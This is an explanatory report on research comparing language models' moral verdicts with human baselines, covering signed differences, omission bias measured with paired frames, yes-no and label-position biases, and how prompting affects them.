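# How Language Models' Moral Verdicts Differ from People's, and in Which Directions

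## What is a consistent departure from human moral judgment?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It calculates how probable each possible next word is given the words so far, picks one, adds it and repeats the process. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of writing, and a model with only this training is called a base model. A base model may well respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in the text it was trained on. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the model into an assistant. They train it on examples of instructions carried out properly and adjust it according to people's ratings of its replies. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to make the model avoid harmful conduct. Most studies cannot separate its effects from those of other post-training.

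People now ask language models moral questions, and some psychologists have proposed using the models in place of human participants in experiments. Both uses have led researchers to give the same vignettes to models and to people. A vignette is a short description of an act or choice, such as a runner taking a shortcut to win a marathon. The respondent says how wrong the act is or what the person ought to do. The human baseline is the average answer of a stated group of people. The signed difference is the model's rating minus that baseline, and its sign shows the direction of the model's departure. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that evaluations of models' ethics focus mainly on whether a model matches human judgments on prepared scenarios.

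Models and people often agree about which acts are worse than others. Researchers have nonetheless claimed that models depart from people in four directions:

1. Models condemn minor wrongs, and wrongs that harm nobody, more harshly than people do.
2. Models lean more heavily towards inaction (omission bias, if the preference survives when the outcomes of acting and not acting trade places), as Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, report.
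3. Where each person gains by not contributing but all lose if nobody contributes, models choose the altruistic option more often, which Cheung and colleagues also report.
4. Models give less weight than people to excuses and circumstances.

These claims are separate, since a model could judge small lies harshly and still be generous with money. Each departure is consistent if the signed difference between the model's judgments and people's has the same sign across many vignettes of the same kind. This is easy to check when researchers report signed differences, but their headline figure is often a correlation.

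### What a correlation leaves out

In 2023 Dillion and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between human ratings of 464 moral vignettes and those of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. The result encouraged the idea that models could stand in for human participants in psychology.

A correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings follow a straight line, and any rising line will do. Suppose people rate four acts 1, 2, 3 and 4 for wrongness, and a model rates the same acts like this:

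| Act | People | Model | Signed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| B | 2 | 2.8 | +0.8 |
| C | 3 | 3.4 | +0.4 |
| D | 4 | 4.0 | 0 |

The correlation is exactly 1, because all four points lie on the line

model = 1.6 + 0.6 × people.

Yet the mean signed difference is +0.6, which is also a poor summary because the model is harsher only on the milder acts. Subtracting the human rating from both sides gives a signed difference of 1.6 − 0.4 × people, which shrinks as the acts get worse and reaches zero at act D. A correlation doesn't show any of this, because adding a constant to every rating or multiplying every rating by a positive number doesn't change it.

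Random error looks different. Let another model miss the human ratings by +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5. Its mean signed difference is zero and its correlation with people falls to 0.91, so by the usual yardstick it agrees with people less than the first model does, though it has no direction at all. (The ends of a scale are an exception. If everybody rates an act 1 and the scale starts at 1, any error has to be upward.)

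The first model's line might only reflect a tendency to avoid low numbers. A rater who never answers below 2 will seem harsh about mild acts, whatever they think of them. One way to check is to reverse the scale and ask how acceptable each act is, so that people answer 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the model takes a harsher view of mild acts, it should answer 2.8, 2.2, 1.6 and 1.0. If it only avoids low numbers, it should answer roughly 4.0, 3.4, 2.8 and 2.2, which would make it seem lenient about the worst act.

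*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings of thirty of Dillion's vignettes by 374 Americans and four models, on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Each person saw either the original vignettes or a reworded set. On the originals, human averages and the ratings of a small version of GPT-4 correlated at 0.99. Subtracting the human average from the model's rating for each act shows that the model rated all fourteen acts that people thought unethical lower than people did, by 1.1 points on average. It rated fifteen of the sixteen acts that people thought ethical higher than people did, and the average gap over all sixteen was 0.7 points. These differences nearly cancel, so the mean signed difference over all thirty acts is about −0.15. The correlation and the overall mean don't reveal that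 the model was harsher about bad acts and warmer about good ones, so signed differences have to be calculated separately for each kind of act.

Among the bad acts, people rated whipping a pony −1.96, and the model rated it 1.6 points lower. People rated shaking a baby until it nearly died −3.49, and the model rated it 0.5 points lower, at −4, the bottom of the scale. The gap is smaller for the worse act, which resembles the made-up example. But the model rated all fourteen acts between −3.47 and −4, and it could not have rated the shaken baby any lower. The model could be especially severe about lesser wrongs, or it could tend to answer near the ends of the scale, and we can't tell which from these ratings alone.

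In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) reran eight published experiments on four models. The models' answers correlated highly with people's but differed systematically. They tended to exaggerate effects that exist in people, partly because they varied less. Those models are long superseded, but in newer work, too, models rank cases much as people do while giving them different ratings.

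Some departures remain however the scale is stretched or shifted. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compared five models with two human samples on a story about a doctor who learns of a colleague's fraudulent billing. The doctor either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Respondents rated the doctor's character and motives on six-point scales. For character, the models' average ratings correlated with those of the first human sample at 0.90 to 0.95, though a high correlation is easy to get with only four versions of the story. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 0.92 while rating the silent doctor and the one who went to the newspaper almost the same, at 4.09 and 4.08.

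Across all the ratings, each model's typical distance from the human averages was 1.1 to 1.4 points. Wu and Dreher computed that distance from squared deviations, so it measures the size of the departure but not its direction. In the signed averages, models rated the doctor's wish to help others 1.13 points higher than people did, and hostile motives 1.07 points lower. These differences are hard to attribute to how people and models use the rating scale, because the models also responded differently to whether the doctor reported the fraud. In the first human sample, reporting it made almost no difference to ratings of the wish to help (a change of −0.01), but it raised those ratings in every model, by 0.65 to 3.52 points. Rescaling the human ratings could not produce that increase. Many of the models' ratings were near the top of the scale, which makes the exact sizes of the differences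 less trustworthy than their direction.

### Contradiction and disagreement

Even when a departure is consistent and is not an artefact of the scale, it matters which of two things happened, because only one is a fault regardless of one's ethical views.

A model contradicts itself when it gives incompatible answers to equivalent questions. If it answers yes when asked whether it approves of a course of action, it should answer no when asked whether it opposes the same course. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, has a neat way to separate a model's stance from the pull of the answer word. Let *p* be the probability that the model backs a course when "yes" is the word for backing it, and *q* the probability when "no" is. Then

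stance = *p* + *q* − 1, and pull of the word = *p* − *q*.

A model with 0.9 on both has a stance of +0.8 and no pull. A model with 0.9 and 0.1 has a stance of zero and a pull of 0.8, because it answers yes nine times in ten regardless of what yes means. A model with 0.5 on both scores zero on stance and pull, as it should, because it is undecided but not inconsistent. The order and labels of the options can also create a pull. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that answers shifted when the labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

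Objecting to this doesn't require a moral theory. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total consequences, and a strict follower of moral rules will disagree about whether to approve of an act, but both will say that a model which approves of it under one phrasing and opposes it under another has got one of the answers wrong. The advice people got from such a model would depend on how they phrased their question.

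Other disagreements are coherent. Huang also had ten recent models rate the options in moral dilemmas under 24 conditions that varied the scale, its direction and the wording. Gemini 3 Flash ranked the dilemmas differently from the other models, and its ranking was stable across conditions. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) covers fifteen models, most of which strongly favoured impartial beneficence (giving strangers' welfare the same weight as one's own circle's) and rejected instrumental harm (hurting some people in order to help more). This combination differs from both laypeople's answers and established moral theories. A utilitarian, for example, would favour impartial beneficence but accept instrumental harm in some cases. Still, the combination contains no contradiction, and many decent people would agree with it.

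A stable rating can also come from a misreading. Schröder and colleagues reworded vignettes in a way that kept most of the words but changed the meaning. People gave +2.6 to someone campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners and −1.35 to someone campaigning to free rightfully convicted ones. The small GPT-4 gave 3.86 and 3.81. It also gave −3.28 to a person who closed a lift door before an elderly mosquito could get in. The model's ratings seem to have followed the familiar wording, and over the whole reworded set its correlation with people's ratings dropped from 0.99 to 0.53. High agreement on well-known vignettes may therefore be partly due to their familiarity, and a departure on an odd one need not reflect a moral leaning.

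### The human average as a standard

Whether a coherent departure counts as a fault depends on what the model is for. A psychologist who wants simulated participants needs the human average, so every consistent departure is an error, even an admirable one. Someone asking for advice doesn't need that average, and might reasonably want to know that the assistant is stricter or more self-sacrificing than most people without considering that a fault. Almeida and colleagues raise the possibility that models could give answers that are systematically more moral than people's, in which case the danger would be making them less moral by training them to match us. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* offers the more practical criterion of judging a bias by how well it performs in the world. That seems sensible, though people will disagree about what performing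 well means for moral verdicts. Huang plots human choices beside the models' as context, not as a target.

Even when experts set the standard, a model's apparent shortfall can come from a flaw in the standard. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined MoReBench, a benchmark that scores a model's analysis of a dilemma against a list of points written by professional philosophers. They found that 44% of the human-written rubrics failed the benchmark's own requirement of generality. Rewriting them to meet it raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. The rubrics are standards for reasoning, not ratings of acts, so this figure does not carry over to vignettes.

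People's ratings may also vary widely around their average. In the data of Schröder and colleagues, people's mean rating for executing a squad of surrendering troops was −2.49, with a standard deviation of 2.37, a spread that is possible only if some raters were at or near −4. The model gave −4 every time, so its rating was harsher than the average but in agreement with some of the raters. Part of the apparent severity in such comparisons comes from comparing a model's nearly constant answers with the mean of many people who disagree.

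The people whose judgments serve as the baseline are mostly Americans who answer surveys online. Schröder and colleagues recruited theirs on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Cheung and colleagues used a representative American sample of 285 in their first experiment. The baseline in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) is a single sample from the survey company Qualtrics, and its author warns against drawing strong conclusions from it. Some baselines are very small, such as the human survey in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which had twenty respondents. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, which is typical of the original vignettes above, the average of twenty people has a standard error of about 0.36 points, against 0.12 for a group of 187. With only twenty respondents, a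 small departure could be impossible to distinguish from sampling error.

Most of the studies use an American baseline, but Wu and Dreher prompted the models to answer as people from Germany. Their human data came from two separate groups. One was recruited through a university mailing list and a psychology magazine's website and had a mean age of 34, and the other came from an online panel and had a mean age of 49. The older group rated the doctor's sense of duty 0.34 points lower than the younger group did. The story was also framed slightly differently for each group, so age or recruitment may not be the reason for the gap, but a model that exactly matched one group's rating would still have differed from the other's by that amount.

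## Do models prefer inaction more than people do?

The claimed lean towards inaction has a well-studied human counterpart called omission bias. People tend to judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful failures to act. Spranca, Minsk and Baron published the classic demonstration in 1991, and Jamison, Yay and Feldman replicated it with 313 people in *Action and inaction in moral judgments and decisions* (2020). Uncertainty seems to make people more reluctant to act. Ritov and Baron found in 1990 that people were less willing to vaccinate when the vaccine's risks were ambiguous.

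A model that advises against arranging an operation may have weighed the operation and decided against it, or it may lean against recommending any intervention. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how to tell the difference by asking the model whether to cancel surgery already scheduled for a patient in the same condition. If the model would neither arrange the surgery nor cancel it, it has given opposite recommendations for the same medical facts, which suggests a preference for inaction.

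Two versions of a dilemma that differ in this way are paired frames. Lee and colleagues built a benchmark of 218 such pairs, called OMIT, and illustrate it with an injured deer. A driver has hit the deer on a forest road and it is suffering. In one frame a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the other frame the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop the friend. "No" means doing nothing in both frames, but the deer's fate differs:

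| Have the waiting friend do it? | Stop the friend who is about to? | What happens to the deer | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Dies quickly in both frames | Consistent |
| No | Yes | Goes on suffering in both frames | Consistent |
| No | No | Suffers in the first, dies in the second | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Dies in the first, suffers in the second | Action bias |

If a model gives usable answers to *n* pairs, its three rates are

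omission bias rate = (number of no–no pairs) / *n*,

action bias rate = (number of yes–yes pairs) / *n*,

frame-consistent rate = (number of yes–no and no–yes pairs) / *n*,

and they add up to 1. A model that answered by tossing a coin would score about 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Its omission bias rate would look substantial although it had no lean at all, so the rate means little until we compare it with the action bias rate. Inaction is also always the "no" answer in OMIT, which means that a mere habit of saying no would raise the omission bias rate too.

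Someone can consistently answer no to both questions, because they concern different acts. A person who believes that doing harm is worse than allowing it can decline both to order the deer's death and to stop it. The fact that something is already planned may also be some reason to leave it alone. If surgery is scheduled, for example, a doctor has presumably recommended it. Lee and colleagues kept bosses and commanders out of the second frame so that obedience couldn't explain a "no", but they allowed friends, colleagues and hospital committees, whose plans might also deserve some deference. People answering the same questions have the same reasons to hold back, so the useful figure is how much more models favor inaction than people do.

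### The comparison with people

That comparison comes from Cheung and colleagues. Their first study tested GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 from Anthropic and Llama 3.1-Instruct from Meta, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). These models and 285 Americans answered 13 moral dilemmas and nine collective action problems. The dilemmas, many of them drawn from earlier research or history, included whether to allow medically assisted suicide and whether to blow the whistle on unethical practices. The researchers asked the models either to decide as a person would or to advise someone who had to decide.

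The models usually endorsed inaction in the moral dilemmas, and they did so more than people did. Dolan reports that they preferred inaction both when acting broke a moral rule and when it didn't. Strictness about rules could explain inaction in many well-known dilemmas, where the only way to help more people is to do something forbidden, but it can't explain inaction when acting breaks no rule.

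Cheung and colleagues preregistered their second study, which had 474 new participants, and reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. The models again showed a stronger preference for inaction than people did. The third study, also preregistered, had 491 participants and used everyday dilemmas, such as whether to help a roommate or how to choose between a partner and friends. These came from posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models still leaned strongly towards inaction, but according to Dolan, the people in this study did not.

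A roommate example in 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* shows how an everyday situation can reverse the default. You are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem, so helping means getting up and leaving the call. Now suppose the meeting hasn't started and you are already sitting with your roommate. Helping now means staying where you are. The article suggests that a person might be equally torn in either case, while a model would reliably favour the roommate in the second. (The article opens with a different pair, asking about a single call whether you would leave it and whether you would stay on it. Answering no to both of those is inconsistent, but it isn't a preference for inaction, because refusing to stay means leaving.)

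404 Media also reports the size of the effect, but only for questions about sacrificing one's own interests to help others. People chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required them to act. The four models chose it about half the time when it required action and 99.25% of the time, on average, when it required none. This gap of almost fifty percentage points doesn't carry over to dilemmas about harm and moral rules, where people also have an omission bias, but it suggests that the default can strongly affect these models' answers.

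The human samples are large enough to give precise averages for each dilemma, but thirteen dilemmas cover only a small part of moral life, and one or two odd ones could shift a model's average a good deal. The Reddit study strengthens the evidence because it found the same lean using different material. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, also reported this lean in GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, so the finding doesn't depend on one release of each model. However, all of these models came from three developers, and newer ones have replaced them. Huang tested ten recent models on dilemmas from the same study, but the scoring measures whether a model favours the greater good or the moral rule, not whether it favours acting.

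### Thirteen models on harder dilemmas

Lee and colleagues tested more models on many more dilemmas. They started from 680 highly ambiguous scenarios in an existing collection called MoralChoice and had GPT-5 rewrite them as paired frames, which left 657 usable pairs. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, then answered every pair in five roles:

- a utilitarian,
- a Kantian, who asks whether everyone could follow the same rule,
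- an Aristotelian, who asks what a virtuous person would do,
- a care ethicist, who looks to relationships and dependence,
- a contractualist, who looks for a choice that nobody could reasonably reject.

They kept a pair only if at least one role favoured one outcome in both frames and at least one other role favoured the opposite outcome in both. In the deer case, for example, one role would have to want the deer killed and another would have to want it left alive, whoever had to intervene. That left the 218 pairs.

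The roles served only to choose the dilemmas. The tested models answered without a role, received each frame separately, and replied yes or no without explanation. The main test covered eight models, and Lee and colleagues later added Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek Chat, GPT-4o, Grok 4.3 and GLM-4.6. The last column below subtracts the action bias rate from the omission bias rate, so a positive number means a lean towards inaction.

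| Model | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent | Lean towards inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.550 | 0.009 | 0.440 | +0.541 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.491 | 0.050 | 0.459 | +0.441 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.450 | 0.023 | 0.528 | +0.427 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.298 | 0.046 | 0.656 | +0.252 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.252 | 0.023 | 0.725 | +0.229 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.220 | 0.018 | 0.762 | +0.202 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.274 | 0.084 | 0.642 | +0.190 |
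| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.179 | 0.005 | 0.817 | +0.174 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.165 | 0.014 | 0.821 | +0.151 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.110 | 0.046 | 0.844 | +0.064 |
| GPT-4o | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.853 | −0.027 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.119 | 0.147 | 0.734 | −0.028 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.063 | 0.227 | 0.710 | −0.164 |

Lee and colleagues call omission bias pervasive, and every model did answer no to both questions at least some of the time, but random answering would produce that too. Ten of the thirteen models answered no to both questions more often than they answered yes to both. For GPT-4o and Grok 4.3, the difference was about six pairs out of 218, too few to count as a lean in either direction. Gemini 2.0 Flash leaned the other way, with about 47 yes–yes pairs against 13 no–no pairs.

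The result for GPT-4o differs from that of Cheung and colleagues, who found a strong preference for inaction in GPT-4o and three other models. The two tests used different dilemmas and different requests. Cheung and colleagues asked for advice or for an imitation of a person's decision, while in OMIT the model makes its own decision. OpenAI may also have updated the model between the tests. We can't tell which of these differences explains the results, but a model's preference for inaction on one set of dilemmas evidently doesn't guarantee the same preference on another.

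Within a family of models, larger ones seem to show less omission bias. Size here means the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, which names like Gemma-3-12B give in billions. From the smaller to the larger model, the omission bias rate fell from 0.550 to 0.298 in Gemma, from 0.491 to 0.110 in Llama and from 0.274 to 0.165 in Qwen. The action bias rate changed by at most 0.07, while the consistent rate rose by between 0.18 and 0.39, so the larger models more often kept the same view of the outcome when the default changed. Three pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, and Lee and colleagues don't claim one, since models in the same family may also differ in their training data and post-training.

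The absolute rates need more caution than the comparisons between models, because they depend on which dilemmas were chosen. Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas on which moral theories disagree, expecting, in line with Ritov and Baron's vaccine study, that hard choices would draw models towards inaction, and the results supported this. The average omission bias rate of the first eight models was about 0.30 on the chosen pairs, 0.17 on a random sample of the same size from all 657 and 0.12 on a sample of the rejected pairs. For the five added models, the averages were 0.166, 0.075 and 0.057. Choosing the longest scenarios instead didn't reliably raise the rate, and choosing those with the most kinds of harm raised it only slightly, so disagreement between the roles predicts omission bias better than either of these does. The 0.30 rate applies to hard cases, and even the random sample came from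 scenarios that MoralChoice classes as highly ambiguous, so the rate on everyday questions may well be lower.

Lee and colleagues tested no people on OMIT, so we can't say whether Gemma's rate of 0.550 is extreme or whether Claude Sonnet 4.5's 0.179 is higher or lower than a typical person's. People also have an omission bias, so their rate on these pairs is unlikely to be zero. If it lies between 0.06 and 0.55, some of these models answer no to both questions more often than people do and others less often. The claim that models in general prefer inaction more than people do therefore depends on the experiments of Cheung and colleagues, and OMIT gives some reason to doubt that it holds for every model.

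### Dilemmas in which models choose to act

Models that lean towards inaction still often choose to intervene. A model that answers a pair in OMIT consistently says "yes" to intervening in one of the two frames. GPT-4o chose to intervene at least once in 94% of the pairs, and even Gemma-3-12B did so in 45%.

The best-known case is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several workers unless someone flips a switch to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the mirror version, the trolley is already heading for the one worker, and flipping the switch would divert it towards the several. Hardly anybody would flip it, so the original version is the informative one. Respondents who flip the switch in the original give the number of deaths more weight than any preference for inaction.

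*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet twelve dilemmas that 1,675 Iranian speakers of Persian and English had answered in earlier studies. One was a trolley problem with three options: push a large stranger into the trolley's path, flip the switch or do nothing. Others involved taking a young man off a ventilator to save five patients, or torturing a criminal to find abducted children. Both models made the utilitarian choice in some scenarios and followed a moral rule in others. In most of these dilemmas the utilitarian choice is to act, so the models don't always choose to do nothing.

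These results are compatible with those of Cheung and colleagues, because a preference for inaction may decide close cases without changing clear ones. OMIT provides some evidence of this, since the average omission bias rate was higher for dilemmas on which the five roles disagreed more. The dilemmas of Barabadi and colleagues also weren't built as paired frames, so a choice to act or to do nothing could come from a view about the outcome. The trolley problem is further weakened as evidence because it is so widely discussed, including what most people would do, and a model that flips the switch may be repeating a popular answer.

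### Can a prompt remove the lean?

Lee and colleagues tried four additions to the prompt on their first eight models. The average rates were:

| Instruction to the model | Omission bias | Action bias | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 0.062 | 0.637 |
| Think step by step, then answer | 0.140 | 0.143 | 0.717 |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 0.207 | 0.111 | 0.682 |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 0.404 | 0.053 | 0.543 |
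| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 0.567 | 0.013 | 0.420 |

Thinking step by step more than halved the omission bias rate. In one dilemma, a doctor's colleague illegally gives medicine to poor patients for free. At first, Llama-3.1-70B would neither report the colleague nor withdraw a report already on its way. When it reasoned step by step, it still declined to report the colleague but chose to withdraw the report, so the patients kept their medicine in both versions.

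The omission bias rate fell by 0.16 on average, but that figure overstates the improvement, because only about half of the drop went into consistent answers and the other half went into action bias. Gemma-3-27B is the clearest example. Its omission bias rate fell from 0.298 to 0.037 while its action bias rate rose from 0.046 to 0.234, leaving it with a bias almost as large as before in the opposite direction.

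The last instruction in the table asks the model to consider the mirror image of the question before giving a final answer. It made the results much worse, even though it seems like the most direct remedy. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 0.063 to 0.683 and Llama-3.1-8B from 0.491 to 0.963. Lee and colleagues think the order of the steps is the cause. Both of the harmful instructions ask for a tentative answer first, and if that answer is a cautious "no", the reasoning that follows may only justify it. That is plausible, but the order of the steps can't fully explain the results, because stating a principle before answering helped most models yet raised Llama-3.1-8B to 0.896.

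Citing moral principles doesn't seem to reliably fix the problem either. Lee and colleagues examined how step-by-step reasoning affected 517 cases in which a model had answered no to both questions. The answers became consistent in 270 cases, stayed the same in 174, and flipped to yes on both questions in 73. The models named an ethical theory or principle in 38% of the cases that became consistent, but also in 30% of those that didn't change and 44% of those that flipped. The instruction to state a principle also forbids the model to use the words "yes" and "no" in the principle, so any improvement might come at least partly from a weaker pull towards the word "no" rather than a weaker preference for inaction.

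## How much of the inaction preference is a habit of answering no?

Most dilemmas given to a model end with a question such as "Do you report your colleague?" and an instruction to answer yes or no. Answering "no" then means declining to act, but "no" is also usually the last option printed. A model that keeps answering "no" may prefer inaction, the word "no" whatever it stands for (a yes–no bias), or whichever option comes last. Using only one wording of each question can't distinguish these explanations, because they all predict the same answers.

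Separating them requires some questions in which "yes" means doing nothing. For the injured deer, four questions would do:

| Situation | Question to the driver | Answer that means doing nothing | What happens if the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend is waiting for your word | Do you have the friend kill the deer? | No | It goes on suffering |
| Friend is waiting for your word | Do you keep quiet? | Yes | It goes on suffering |
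| Friend is about to kill it | Do you stop the friend? | No | It dies quickly |
| Friend is about to kill it | Do you let the friend go ahead? | Yes | It dies quickly |

Doing nothing leads to each outcome equally often, as in the paired frames of OMIT, but here "yes" also means inaction as often as "no" does.

Suppose a model answers many dilemmas in all four versions. It chooses inaction 80% of the time when inaction is "no" and 50% of the time when inaction is "yes". Let *I* be its preference for inaction and *N* its preference for "no", both in percentage points away from an even split. Then

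50 + *I* + *N* = 80,

50 + *I* − *N* = 50.

The average of the two rates is 65%, so *I* is 15 points. The gap between them is 30 points, and half of that gives an *N* of 15 points. A researcher who had used only the first wording would have reported a 30-point preference for inaction, twice the real one. (The formulas for stance and the pull of the word given earlier yield +0.3 and −0.3 for this model, because they run from −1 to +1.)

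This calculation assumes that a preference for the word "no" shifts answers by the same amount in both wordings, which can't be true near the ends of the scale. A model that already chooses inaction 99% of the time has almost no room to say "no" more often.

### The gap in people and in models

Cheung and colleagues tested for this bias by rewording their dilemmas. For the scenarios based on Reddit posts, they asked about both a course of action and its opposite. According to 404 Media, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between "yes" and "no", while the four models' differences ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points, about two to seven times the human difference.

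The article doesn't explain how the researchers calculated these gaps. If they calculated them in the same way as the 30-point gap in the example, half of each gap comes from the word "no". In a test where inaction is always "no", the word would then add about 2 points to people's apparent preference for inaction and between 5 and 17 points to the models'. A model could therefore seem to prefer inaction up to 15 points more than people do without being any more reluctant to act. If the reported figures are already halved, this difference could be up to 29 points.

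The bias also varies between models. In the earlier version of the paper, Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported that the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" in moral dilemmas. GPT-4o is also one of the four models in the published study, which all had gaps of at least 9.8 points on the Reddit scenarios. The dilemmas were different, so these results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that one set of questions isn't enough to show that a model lacks the bias.

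### When the same choice always has the same label

Multiple-choice questions avoid the word "no" but can introduce a similar problem. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) gave models dilemmas about a driverless car with failed brakes. The model had to choose between "Case 1" and "Case 2", which differed in who would die and sometimes in whether the car would swerve. Takemoto concluded that models' choices broadly matched people's on priorities such as saving more lives and putting people before pets.

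Oh and Demberg repeated the experiment with Llama 2 and got nearly the same results. They then checked how Takemoto's program had generated the scenarios. In all 24,805 scenarios that offered a choice between intervening and not intervening, intervening had the same label. A model that always picked one label, without reading the scenarios, would have appeared to have an absolute preference about intervening. The labels were also unbalanced in most of the other comparisons, though less completely.

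Llama 2 favoured some labels over others. When Oh and Demberg changed "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", it nearly always chose (B) or gave no usable answer, and almost all its apparent moral preferences reversed. They generated new scenarios in which every feature appeared about equally often under each label, and tested more models. Larger models such as GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B still had some consistent preferences, but Oh and Demberg found it hard to say that the models preferred either intervening or not intervening.

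Even on the balanced scenarios, answers depended on trivial details. Changing the labels to letters altered 20% of Llama-3.1-70B's answers, and swapping the two labels altered 37%. The model gave the same answer across all sixteen versions of the prompt in only 12.6% of the scenarios. That is poor consistency, but far above the roughly 0.003% that coin tosses would produce. The model was most consistent about saving people over pets and saving more lives, and much less consistent about age or sex. Models also answered consistently when one option killed nobody. The labels seem to matter most when a model has no strong preference.

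These models are old now, and Oh and Demberg didn't test the reworded prompts on people. Their results are a good reason to distrust any preference for inaction measured with fixed labels, but they don't show how large the problem is in current models.

### Separating the word from its position and meaning

Huang addresses that with a much larger set of questions. The paper first appeared in July 2026, but this report uses the November revision, which has a new title and a different conclusion. It covers twenty dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Huang ran most models at several reasoning settings, which gave 23 configurations and 1.35 million answers. Nineteen of the dilemmas are taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues.

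The basic question is "Do you approve of this course? Answer only with yes or no", together with a twin that replaces "approve" with "oppose". The gap between the two is the earlier *p* − *q*, which is positive if the model backs the course more often when that means saying yes. Changing the verb changes three things together:

- the verdict, meaning whether backing the course requires affirming or denying what was asked,
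- the word, "yes" or "no",
- the position, first or last in the list of options.

In a simplified form of Huang's method, the gap is the sum of their effects:

gap with "yes or no" = verdict + word + position.

Printing the options as "no or yes" reverses the effect of position and leaves the others alone:

gap with "no or yes" = verdict + word − position.

Half the difference between these gaps is the effect of position, and their average is the combined effect of the verdict and the word. To separate those two, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. The model answered with "A" for yes and "B" for no, then the reverse, with the labels printed in both orders. Averaging the results cancels any preference for a letter or position, so the remaining gap is due to the verdict.

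Suppose a model has a verdict effect of +0.4, a word effect of −0.4 and no position effect. Its gap is zero whichever order the options are in, so it would look perfectly consistent in an ordinary test. When letters replace "yes" and "no" as the answers, the word effect, which favours "no", disappears and the gap becomes +0.4.

Huang found both kinds of model. The largest visible gaps came almost entirely from the word and its position. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a word effect of −0.70, a strong bias towards "no", while GPT-5.4 mini's was only −0.03. Both were close to undecided on nearly all the dilemmas, so indecision alone doesn't make a model say no. Many of Sonnet 4.5's answers were unusable, so the size of its effect is less certain than the direction. The bias also shrank sharply when arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no", as expected if the word itself was responsible.

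Several of the newest models had almost no visible gap but a substantial verdict effect. The largest effect was +0.42, in GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning, which had a visible gap of −0.08. Huang repeated the test with five sets of labels at three reasoning settings, and the effect was positive all fifteen times. For words, a negative value means "no". If the sign works the same way here, Luna tended toward affirming what it was asked, which would work against a preference for inaction in questions where acting means saying yes.

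However, this effect depends heavily on the verbs. Huang also rewrote the questions as Cheung and colleagues had, so that answering "yes" supported one course in the first question and the other in the second, without relying on "approve" and "oppose". Luna's verdict effect dropped to between +0.07 and +0.13, and the uncertainty intervals included zero. So the +0.42 probably doesn't reflect a general willingness to agree and may have more to do with how Luna treats approval and opposition.

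Repeating a question in the same words doesn't reveal these effects. At a setting that allows random variation, 40% of the rating questions that Huang repeated got identical answers every time. For the typical configuration, chance accounted for about a tenth of the variation between wordings, and the wording itself accounted for the rest. A researcher who repeats a single wording could therefore get a very precise estimate of a preference that comes from the phrasing.

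### Why a small gap can mislead

A yes–no bias is easiest to see when a model is undecided. Huang describes this with a model's stance on a dilemma, θ, measured separately with rating scales. The probability that it backs a course is then

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± *m*)/*s*)),

where *m* is its susceptibility to the wording and a small *s* means that it is decisive. The sign in front of *m* depends on which answer stands for the course.

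If a model has a susceptibility of 0.2 and an *s* of 0.4, its answers to the two wordings differ by 24 percentage points on a dilemma where θ is zero and by 11 points where θ is 0.8. For a more decisive model with the same susceptibility and an *s* of 0.1, the difference is 76 points where θ is zero and 0.2 points where θ is 0.8. A test made up of easy questions could therefore find no bias in a very susceptible model.

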